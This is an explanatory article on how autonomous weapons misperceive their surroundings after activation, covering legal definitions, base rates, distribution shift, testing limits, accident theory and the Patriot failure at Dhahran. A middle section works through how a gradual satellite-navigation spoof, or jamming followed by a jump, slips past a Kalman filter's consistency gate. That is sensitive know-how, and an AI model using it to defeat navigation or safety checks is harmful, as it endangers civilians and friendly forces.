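# Sensor error, spoofing and environmental change in autonomous weapons after activation

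## What happens between activation and attack

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human intervention in those tasks. Activation is the moment a person enables the weapon to do this. Ship guns that fire on incoming missiles can work this way, as can mines and some loitering munitions, which are small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until a target appears. The time between activation and attack may be seconds or most of an hour. During that time, the weapon acts on an environment model, which is everything its software assumes or estimates about its surroundings, including maps, its own position, nearby objects and patterns learned from data.

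A misperception is a false estimate in the environment model that the weapon accepts as true. It can lead to an unintended engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. If the victims are one's own or allied forces, the attack is called fratricide. Humans also make these mistakes. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, with human operators making most of the mistakes. With an autonomous weapon, however, nobody has to check the target again between activation and impact.

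### Defining the weapon and the moment of activation

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The wording is almost unchanged from 2012. The 2023 version drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is about the same (Human Rights Watch, 2023). According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive, so the definition may change.

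The US definition of an autonomous weapon depends largely on the word "select", whose meaning is clearest in contrast with semi-autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A commander who sends a munition against a particular column of tanks is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who sends the same munition against any tank of a given model within a set area is using an autonomous one. Work describes the difference as one of order. A person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. He accepts that selection after activation makes unintended engagements more likely.

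The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Under this definition, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the force when it fits a generalized target profile. A target profile is the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar emission, a heat shape or an image class. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, concludes: "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user."

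The ICRC defines activation as the point from which a weapon system no longer needs a person to select and engage targets. It argues that an attack, in the legal sense, begins at activation rather than when the weapon finds a target, but acknowledges that others disagree. Under its definition, a weapon is not autonomous just because it navigates automatically or homes in on a target that someone has already designated.

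A third wording comes from the group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out those tasks. Consensus on the text is provisional, and the group's mandate now runs to 2028, as the news outlet Anews reported. The extra verb, "identify", could matter because a government might argue that a person who specified the target had already identified it, and that the weapon therefore falls outside the definition. The experts seem to have anticipated this argument, since they added that a weapon still counts when a human operator sets the target's parameters.

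The three texts agree on most weapons but differ on borderline cases. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, whereas the US directive does not apply to mines. Both include systems that a supervisor can override. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on how people use it. Anduril's Altius drones could reportedly fly a whole mission alone, but their operators have made the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*.

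None of these definitions requires machine learning. They describe what a weapon does after activation, so they cover some older weapons. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters by homing on their emissions, and according to Just Security it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. Work's American examples include CAPTOR and LOCAAS. CAPTOR, from 1979, was a torpedo anchored to the sea floor that listened for hostile submarines and ignored surface ships. LOCAAS, a small cruise munition, could fly out up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything whose signature matched its stored library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with larger search areas and longer missions.

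Even an autonomous weapon without a neural network can misperceive its environment. A radar-seeking munition relies on a few simple assumptions about its surroundings, including that a certain kind of transmitter in a certain area is an enemy air-defence radar. If a friendly unit switches on a similar radar there, the munition can mistake it for an enemy one.

### From sensor signal to attack

In *Target profiles*, Richard Moyes (2019) reduces the process to sensors, analysis and force, with no human engagement along the way. Locating an error requires dividing the process into smaller steps. The steps below are generic, and real designs merge or repeat some of them.

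| Step | Set before launch | Estimated in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | Sensor type, waveband, resolution, calibration | The reading at this instant, noise included |
| Position estimate | Launch point, maps, coordinates of the search area | Own position, speed and heading, with their uncertainty |
| Detection | Threshold that separates an object from background | Which parts of the signal are objects |
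| Classification | Target profile, and the score that counts as a match | How well this object fits the profile |
| Engagement rule | Permitted area, time window, number of attacks | Whether each condition holds now |
| Attack | Warhead, fuse setting, last point for breaking off | Aim point and time to impact |

The left-hand column is long because autonomy depends on preparation. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found that autonomy is feasible only where software developers can express the task as a mathematical problem and map or model the operating environment in advance. That map or model stays the same during the flight unless something updates it.

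The sensor turns heat, light, sound or radio energy into numbers, which have not yet been classified as a truck or a tank. Meanwhile, the weapon estimates its own position. Many weapons do this by combining global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, with inertial navigation, which uses onboard accelerometers and gyroscopes. Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, but it adds up measured acceleration to get speed and adds up speed to get distance. A small constant error in the accelerometer therefore grows into a large error in position, at first roughly with the square of the time. The position estimate keeps drifting unless a satellite fix corrects it.

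Detection uses a threshold to separate candidate objects from the background. Lowering the threshold catches more real objects but also produces more false alarms, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error. Classification then compares each candidate with the target profile. In the older weapons that Work describes, the software compares an object's measured characteristics with a library of approved targets, and the weapon does not attack if there is no match. A learned model instead scores the candidate using patterns learned from its training images. Automated target recognition has existed in some form since the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that, as of 2017, its performance still fell rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather.

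A target profile can contain only what a sensor can measure, and military status is not measurable. This hardly matters for targets such as incoming missiles and warships, which are military objectives by nature. The ICRC notes that militaries have generally kept autonomous weapons to targets of that sort, mostly in places without civilians. But a lorry's status depends on who is using it and for what, and a profile will fit an army lorry and a grain lorry of the same build equally well.

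An engagement rule combines the estimates, and the weapon attacks if the object matches the profile, lies inside the permitted area and appears within the permitted time. The permission state is the set of actions the software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. Designers can add a runtime monitor, software that checks during operation whether the system is still within the conditions it was designed for, and let it narrow the permission state if the system is not. They can also include a way to abort an attack, which means ending it before impact, either by human command or by the weapon's own rule.

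All of these checks rely on estimates. The weapon checks whether its estimated position is inside the permitted area, so an earlier positioning error can let it pass the check while it is outside the area, with no sign of a fault. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, helps when the sensors fail for different reasons, but much less when a single cause, such as smoke in front of two cameras, degrades them together.

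### Error, falsification and change

In the simplest kind of misperception, the weapon misreads its surroundings without anyone trying to deceive it. Examples include inertial drift and a recognition model that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle in heavy rain. One common source is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

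Falsification requires an adversary. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. A decoy is a physical object made to match a target profile, and an adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a recognition model misclassify it. The adversary may also have poisoned the model's training data long before launch, tampering with it so that the model makes the errors the adversary wants. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

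Jamming is hard to classify as either spoofing or sensor error. It is hostile, but it drowns out a signal with noise rather than supplying a false one. If the weapon then relies on its inertial sensors and drifts, the position error comes from those sensors, and the adversary has only removed the signal that would have corrected it.

Environmental change is harder to see as an error, because the estimate was true when the person activated the weapon. Designers of the 1980s Tomahawk anti-ship missile had to plan for such change. According to Work, the missile flew to where a ship was expected to be and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots may be anywhere within 5 nautical miles after ten minutes and within 10 after twenty, so doubling the delay quadruples the area to search. Any other ship in that area becomes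 a possible target. Just Security gives an example on land, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. People can stop being lawful targets much faster, since a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded becomes protected within seconds.

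The US directive's term "failure" is much broader than misperception. It covers jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, but also human error, coding mistakes and malfunctions. A mechanical breakdown, such as a stopped motor, can leave all the weapon's estimates correct. A hardware fault causes misperception only if it produces a false reading that the software keeps using, as a cracked lens might.

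### A forty-minute flight

In this invented example, a brigade wants to hit a truck park 40 minutes' flight away. Recent reconnaissance pictures show fourteen army trucks there and no civilians. The operator sets a loitering munition to search for heavy trucks in a 500-by-500-metre square centred on the park, and permits one attack between 38 and 45 minutes after launch. The operator activates the munition at launch.

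At minute 10 enemy jamming cuts off the satellite signals. Inertial navigation takes over, and its error grows by 10 metres a minute (real drift is less regular). At minute 22 the army trucks drive away. At minute 30 a dozen civilian grain lorries pull into the park for the night. By minute 40 the software places the munition above the centre of the park, but the munition is 300 metres to the east, over the yard of a haulage firm and 50 metres outside the square. The camera picks up a lorry that fits the profile. Every condition in the engagement rule appears to hold, so the munition dives.

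At that moment, the position in the environment model was wrong, and so was the assumption that heavy trucks in this square belong to the army. Nobody had entered that assumption explicitly, but the choice of profile and area implied it. The system correctly classified the object as a heavy truck.

Sensor error and environmental change were each enough to make the munition hit a civilian lorry. With perfect position data, it would still have hit a grain lorry in the truck park. With the drift, it would have hit the haulage yard even if the army trucks had stayed where they were. An investigator who found the drift and looked no further would have missed the environmental change.

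Spoofing could lead to the same attack as jamming. If a transmitter feeds the receiver false satellite signals that shift its calculated position by the same 300 metres, the munition destroys the same lorry in the same yard. With jamming, however, the software detects the loss of signal, and its designers know roughly how fast inertial errors grow. It could therefore estimate an error of 300 metres, compare that with the 250 metres from the centre of the square to its edge, and hold fire. After successful spoofing, the receiver reports a fix accurate to a few metres, so a rule of that kind would not be triggered. The enemy could also leave the signals alone and park heated plywood trucks in the square, which the munition would misclassify despite having the correct position.

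The departure of the army trucks leaves even less trace, because no measurement is wrong. A sharper camera or better navigation would only make the munition hit a grain lorry more precisely. A narrower target profile that fits only the army's own model of truck would help, but only until the army starts to requisition grain lorries. The ICRC sees a duty for commanders to allow, at activation, for reasonably foreseeable changes, and the commander might have foreseen that the trucks would leave the truck park.

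Two other endings look the same from the ground but involve no misperception. In the first, the position estimate stays correct, but a control fin seizes at minute 39 and the munition falls on the haulage yard. In the second, the commander knows that the grain lorries are due at minute 30 and launches to hit them. The attack does what he intended, so it raises the question of an unlawful order, not an unintended engagement.

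Suppose finally that a reconnaissance drone stays over the park and the operator watches the grain lorries arrive. The operator now knows what is in the park, but the weapon's model is still wrong and ten minutes remain before the attack. The operator can stop it only if the munition can receive an abort command and the enemy is not jamming that link as well.

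## Why a model of the battlefield goes wrong

The munition in the truck-park example destroyed a civilian truck even though its classifier correctly recognized it as a heavy truck. Probability theory, machine learning and navigation engineering all predict errors of this sort, even for sensors that work as designed. Each prediction depends on assumptions, some of which fail in war. There is a separate dispute, mostly among sociologists, about whether careful people can stop such errors from becoming accidents.

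### Few targets among many civilians

Suppose that a weapon searches an area containing 5 military trucks and 500 civilian ones. It detects 95% of the military trucks and raises a false alarm on 2% of the civilian ones. On average, that gives 4.75 correct detections and 10 false ones, so only about 32% of the detections are real targets. In general,

$$\text{real share of detections} = \frac{d\,m}{d\,m + f\,c}$$

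where $m$ and $c$ are the numbers of military and civilian trucks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate.

Now suppose civilian traffic doubles after launch, perhaps because a destroyed bridge has diverted it. The sensor works as before, but 2% of 1,000 civilian trucks is 20 false alarms, and the share of detections that are real falls to about 19%. The truck park was the extreme case, because once the army trucks had left, $m$ was zero and every detection was false.

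Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the weapon detected every military truck, only a third of its detections in the original traffic would be military trucks. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more, but for 95% of detections to be correct, that rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.05%, or one civilian truck in 2,000. If the weapon attacked only trucks that matched on two separate looks, and the errors in those looks were independent, about 96% of its targets would be military. But a civilian truck that resembles an army truck on the first look will probably resemble one on the second. If the same civilian trucks cause the false alarms each time, the military share of targets stays near 32%.

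The same arithmetic can make a weapon look much better in trials than in use. On a test range with 5 military and 5 civilian trucks, 98% of this sensor's detections would be correct.

The 95% and 2% are illustrative, and the calculation treats all civilian trucks as equally likely to cause a false alarm, although delivery vans would probably cause fewer than retired army lorries. The calculation also leaves out what happens after a detection. An operator with fifteen alarms on a screen can examine each one, but an autonomous weapon that attacks the first match has roughly a one-in-three chance of hitting a military truck.

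### When the training data no longer fit

The base-rate calculation held the sensor's error rates fixed. A learned classifier's error rates apply only to data like the data its developers measured them on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) sorts distribution shifts by which probabilities change. Here $x$ is the input, such as a camera image, and $y$ is its correct label. $p(x)$ describes how often each kind of image occurs, $p(y)$ how common each class is, $p(y \mid x)$ which label is correct for a given image, and $p(x \mid y)$ what images a given class produces.

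| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | Snow covers trucks that the model knows only from summer images |
| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | Rescue workers start wearing an army's discarded uniforms |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Civilian traffic doubles, but each type of truck looks the same |

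Under covariate shift, the kinds of images a model receives change, but the correct answer for any particular image does not. An army truck covered in snow is still an army truck. A perfect model would therefore make no extra mistakes, but a real model has learned the answers only for the sorts of images in its training data and has to extrapolate to the rest. Weather is one cause of the shift. Hodge and colleagues also list blurred cameras, sensor mountings that wear and start to vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

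Concept shift is harder to notice because the inputs can look familiar. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives changes in military uniforms and legal definitions as examples. In the pure case, the same clothes appear on the same streets, but different people are wearing them. Software that looks for unfamiliar images would have nothing to flag, so somebody has to learn who now wears the uniform and relabel the data. In practice, the army's new uniform would also appear, adding a covariate shift. Colijn and Podar expect a model's training environment to become a worse guide the longer a conflict lasts.

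The doubled traffic in the truck calculation is a label shift. Military trucks fell from about 1% of all trucks to 0.5%, while military and civilian trucks each looked the same as before. In theory, this is the easiest shift to correct. Given the new mix of traffic, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that a detected truck is military, and the software can then require a closer match before attacking. A munition already in flight would have to receive the new mix or estimate it from the same error-prone detections.

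Hodge and colleagues also apply the term label shift to the arrival of an entirely new class, which causes a different problem because many classifiers can output only classes from a fixed list. Suppose the list is tank, truck and bus, and the camera is pointed at a combine harvester. The network gives the three classes raw scores of 2, 0 and −1. A standard function called softmax then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100%, by raising the number $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The harvester comes out as 84% tank, 11% truck and 4% bus. Scores of −8, −10 and −11 would give exactly the same percentages, although the harvester would then fit every class far worse. The 84% therefore means only that "tank" fits better than the other classes on the list.

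Adding a "none of these" class helps a system reject objects similar to the examples developers collect for that class, but they cannot collect examples of everything. A high confidence threshold does not reliably exclude strange objects either. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, describes a study in which neural networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

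Developers often assume that the data in training, testing and use all come from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. They illustrate how it fails with a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions a European car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn another sign because of how it was trained. As in the last two cases, a weapon can misread an object even in the kind of place it was designed for.

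### How a false position passes the check

A Kalman filter is a common way to combine inertial measurements with satellite fixes, weighting each source by its expected error. The filter first predicts the weapon's current position from its last estimated position, its speed and the acceleration measured since, and calculates how uncertain that prediction is. When a satellite fix arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction and moves its estimate part of the way towards the fix, going further if the prediction is less certain.

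Before using the fix, the filter can apply a consistency gate, which rejects measurements too far from the prediction. In one dimension, a common gate accepts a fix $z$ if

$$|z - \hat{x}| \le 3\sqrt{P + R}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the predicted position, $P$ is the variance of the prediction error and $R$ is the variance of the error in the fix. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the errors follow a bell curve and the filter has the right values for $P$ and $R$, the gate wrongly rejects only about one genuine fix in 370.

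Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 4 metres and the fix has one of 3 metres. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 5 metres (the square root of 16 + 9), so a gate set at three standard deviations accepts fixes up to 15 metres from the prediction. If a spoofer suddenly moves the reported position by 300 metres, the filter rejects the fix.

The spoofer could instead start at the true position and move the false one sideways by 1 metre every second, with one fix per second. The first false fix is 1 metre from the prediction and passes easily. With these variances, the filter moves its estimate 64% of the way to each fix, because 16/25 is 0.64, so its estimate is now 0.64 metres wrong. The second fix is 2 metres from the truth but only 1.36 metres from the new prediction. The gap eventually settles at about 1.6 metres, barely a tenth of what the gate allows.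 After five minutes the position estimate is almost 300 metres wrong, and the filter has not rejected a single fix. (This leaves out random noise and keeps $P$ constant.)

The gate fails here because the filter treats errors in the fixes as random, averaging zero and independent from one second to the next. The spoofer's errors all point the same way, and each accepted fix shifts the prediction the filter uses to check the next one.

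A comparison over a longer period might reveal the spoofing. If the software also kept a position estimate from inertial sensors alone, five minutes of spoofing would open a gap of 300 metres, while the sensors in the truck-park example would drift by only about 50. But the spoofer could slow the shift in reported position to 10 metres a minute, the rate at which those sensors drift anyway. From minute 10 to minute 40, the shift would total the same 300 metres, and the software could attribute the whole gap to inertial error.

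An impatient spoofer can jam the satellite signals first. While no fixes arrive, the filter's position estimate correctly becomes less certain, and the gate widens. If the standard deviation of the prediction grows to 150 metres, the gate accepts fixes up to about 450 metres away, so a sudden jump of 300 metres passes. If the gate stayed narrow, the filter would reject genuine fixes when they came back. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases like these, in which a machine keeps operating with apparent confidence while its assumptions drift away from reality. Barak Or heads a company in this field, but the problem follows from the arithmetic of the gate.

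### What 300 successful tests can show

One response to these problems is to test the complete weapon and count its failures. Suppose it completes 300 test flights without an unintended engagement. If each flight independently has the same probability $p$ of failure, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p$ = 1%, that chance is about 5%. A weapon with a higher failure rate would have at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 flights, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

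The same reasoning works for any number of flights $n$. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a complication rate of zero as proof of safety. They state the rule for samples of more than 30.

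The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. The testers would need 30,000 flights without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. A single failure in the original 300 flights would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Weapon tests can easily violate both conditions. Three hundred flights over the same range, past the same parked vehicles, largely repeat the same test. Running the same software 300 times in a simulator on identical inputs may provide only as much evidence as one trial. A software update can also change the failure probability, and then the count has to start again.

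The probability also depends on the surroundings. Suppose all 300 flights take place in summer, but a fifth of the attacks in the war take place in snow. The tests put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in summer but no limit on the rate in snow, which could be 100%. The overall rate could therefore be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. If the testers instead make 60 of the 300 flights in snow and see no failures, the upper limit for snow is still 5%.

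Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Four seasons, day and night, three kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain make 96 combinations. At 300 flights each, testers would need 28,800 flights, before adding any jamming or decoys. Engineers can reasonably reduce that number where they can use physics to interpolate. For example, a lens that works at 0 and 20 degrees will probably work at 10. Interpolation is less reliable for software. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers shut down when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it.

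The rule also fails in war because an enemy can choose the conditions, which does not happen in surgery. If one paint pattern always makes the weapon attack the wrong vehicle, and the pattern appears in one test flight in a thousand, the weapon has a 74% chance of passing all 300 flights. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on as many vehicles as he likes, making the fault much more common than it was in testing.

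### Whether careful organizations can prevent accidents

If testing cannot find every fault, safety depends on what happens when an unknown one appears. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems. His argument depends on two properties, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarize in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. In a system with both properties, small faults combine unexpectedly and spread before anybody can work out what to do. Perrow called these accidents normal because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

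Scharre's best case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he retells from Perrow's account. Moisture from a leaky seal shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for another system covered the light that would have shown it was closed. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. None of the faults was serious alone, and the operators could not tell which instruments to trust.

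Adding safeguards does not necessarily solve the problem, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. He assumes that the weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions, so his argument does not depend on poor engineering. He defines risk as the probability of a failure combined with its consequences. The consequences depend on what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops. Damage potential depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, range and speed of attack, and on how long the correction takes.

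His main example compares weapons that could share the same radar-seeking sensor and the same fault, but could do very different amounts of damage. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. If the sensor mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the missile can hit it only if it is in the missile's narrow field of view during those minutes. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, though it can destroy only one. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. If a person had to approve each of the drone's attacks, they could stop it after the first mistake.

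An enemy adds to the risk by actively looking for ways to make a weapon fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. Scharre concludes that better design, testing and training can reduce the risk but never remove it. He is especially concerned about a fault common to many weapons, because they could all fail at once, while thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

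This comparison shows that autonomous weapons can have worse worst cases, but not that they cause more harm on average. Suppose a supervised weapon makes one wrong attack in 1,000 missions, while an autonomous drone fails in one mission in 10,000 but then makes six wrong attacks. The drone makes fewer wrong attacks per mission (0.0006 against 0.001). Scharre acknowledges that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, and that the risks may be manageable for very simple autonomous weapons in limited, controlled settings.

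His preferred remedy is to keep a person in the system as a fail-safe. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research also starts from Perrow but is less optimistic about that remedy. Its 2016 paper, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, describes human-machine teams as insufficient by themselves, partly because automation can make it hard for supervisors to understand what the machine is doing when they need to intervene.

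Perrow's opponents point to organizations that do dangerous work at high speed and rarely have disasters. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard American aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover land jets on a short, moving deck. For each landing, the crew must set four arresting-gear engines to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. For the whole fleet, experienced crew members estimated six or seven serious errors in twenty years. The researchers estimated the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one in a million.

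They attribute this record to organization as much as to equipment. Up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship may listen to the settings, and crew members repeat them in two places. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who stressed that the theory's supporters do not naively believe that humans behave with perfect rationality.

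Dulac and colleagues reject much of this interpretation. They argue that air traffic control, another favourite example, is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart and work in separate sectors, so they have time to correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. If so, these cases support Perrow, who never claimed that loosely coupled systems must fail. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities, and that in wartime the crew's safety has to be weighed against the mission.

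The record is also narrower than it may seem. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original studies examined subunits, such as flight operations, which did not necessarily represent the whole organization. The *Enterprise*, for example, had an excellent record with arresting gear but ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought the grounding might have been partly due to an unusually demanding exercise.

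But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic. They argue that he treats extra safeguards as the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling between parts. Engineers also don't have to predict every accident to limit its effects. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. Similarly, a small fuel tank limits how far a munition can stray, whatever has gone wrong.

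The methods of high-reliability organizations seem most useful for autonomous weapons before launch, when several people can check the map, the target profile and the age of the reconnaissance pictures, and any of them can stop the launch. Carrier crews' most important safeguard is a person who notices something odd and interrupts the operation, but an autonomous weapon may have no such person after activation. Perrow's theory fits the phase after activation better, at least for complex weapons that attack within seconds of finding a match.

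Neither theory provides a failure rate. If a weapon has any constant chance of failing on each mission, it will almost certainly fail after enough missions, but how many depends on the rate. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident reaches 50% after about 7,000 missions. With a rate of one in a million, it takes about 700,000. Accidents could be called "inevitable" for both weapons, and Scharre says that designers often cannot predict the rate accurately. The other results have the same limitation. The base-rate formula needs a measured false-alarm rate, the consistency gate doesn't measure how often enemies will spoof a weapon, and the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate under the test conditions.

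Even when the number of failures is known, the failure rate depends on what that number is divided by. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18%. But 60 batteries were in the field and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, according to a Pentagon advisory panel that Scharre cites. Dividing the same two losses by those opportunities gives a rate of roughly one in a million or lower.

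## Accident investigations of automated air defences

Governments have investigated a few accidents with automated air defences and published at least some of their findings. Armed forces automated air defence early because a crew may have only seconds or minutes to stop a missile. People normally supervise these systems and in some modes must approve every shot, so not every case below involves an autonomous weapon. But in each case, software tracked and identified objects in the sky, and a crew or the weapon itself relied on the result.

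### A slow clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. An American battery of Patriot surface-to-air missiles was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

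Patriot's radar first scans the whole sky. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The software then processes only echoes from a limited area around that point, known as the range gate, and an echo there confirms the Scud. At Dhahran, the software ignored a real Scud's echo because it fell outside the gate. A navigation filter's gate can fail in the opposite way, by accepting a spoofed satellite fix.

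The computer counted time since start-up in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a precision of 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer cut off the remaining digits, which made each tenth about 0.000000095 seconds too short. In 100 hours it counted 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds}$$

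A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere the GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres. At either speed, the battery's radar was searching the wrong area. Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours, and this battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

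The prediction depends on the interval between two radar detections, and an error shared by both times almost cancels out, so a slow clock does not fully explain the failure. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. This partial repair made a harmless rounding error serious, because the computer was now subtracting a time with the error from a time without it.

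The GAO describes no alarm that would have told the crew about the shift. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders did not use external ones because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli crews did use them, and their data, which reached the Patriot project office in Alabama on 11 February, showed a 20% shift after eight hours. Army officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this by simple proportion, but they did not because they assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. Ten days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

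The Army had released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long operation. Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours, whereas in Saudi Arabia the batteries stayed in one place and faced much faster targets. These new conditions made the existing clock error dangerous.

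### A gun that fired at a friendly decoy

A different kind of error occurred at sea in the same month. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that gives ships a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at targets without crew approval. Brian Hall, an analyst for the US Joint Staff, cites it in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) as an example of the defences that have used lethal force autonomously for decades. He thinks the record of such systems shows a need for safeguards against fratricide.

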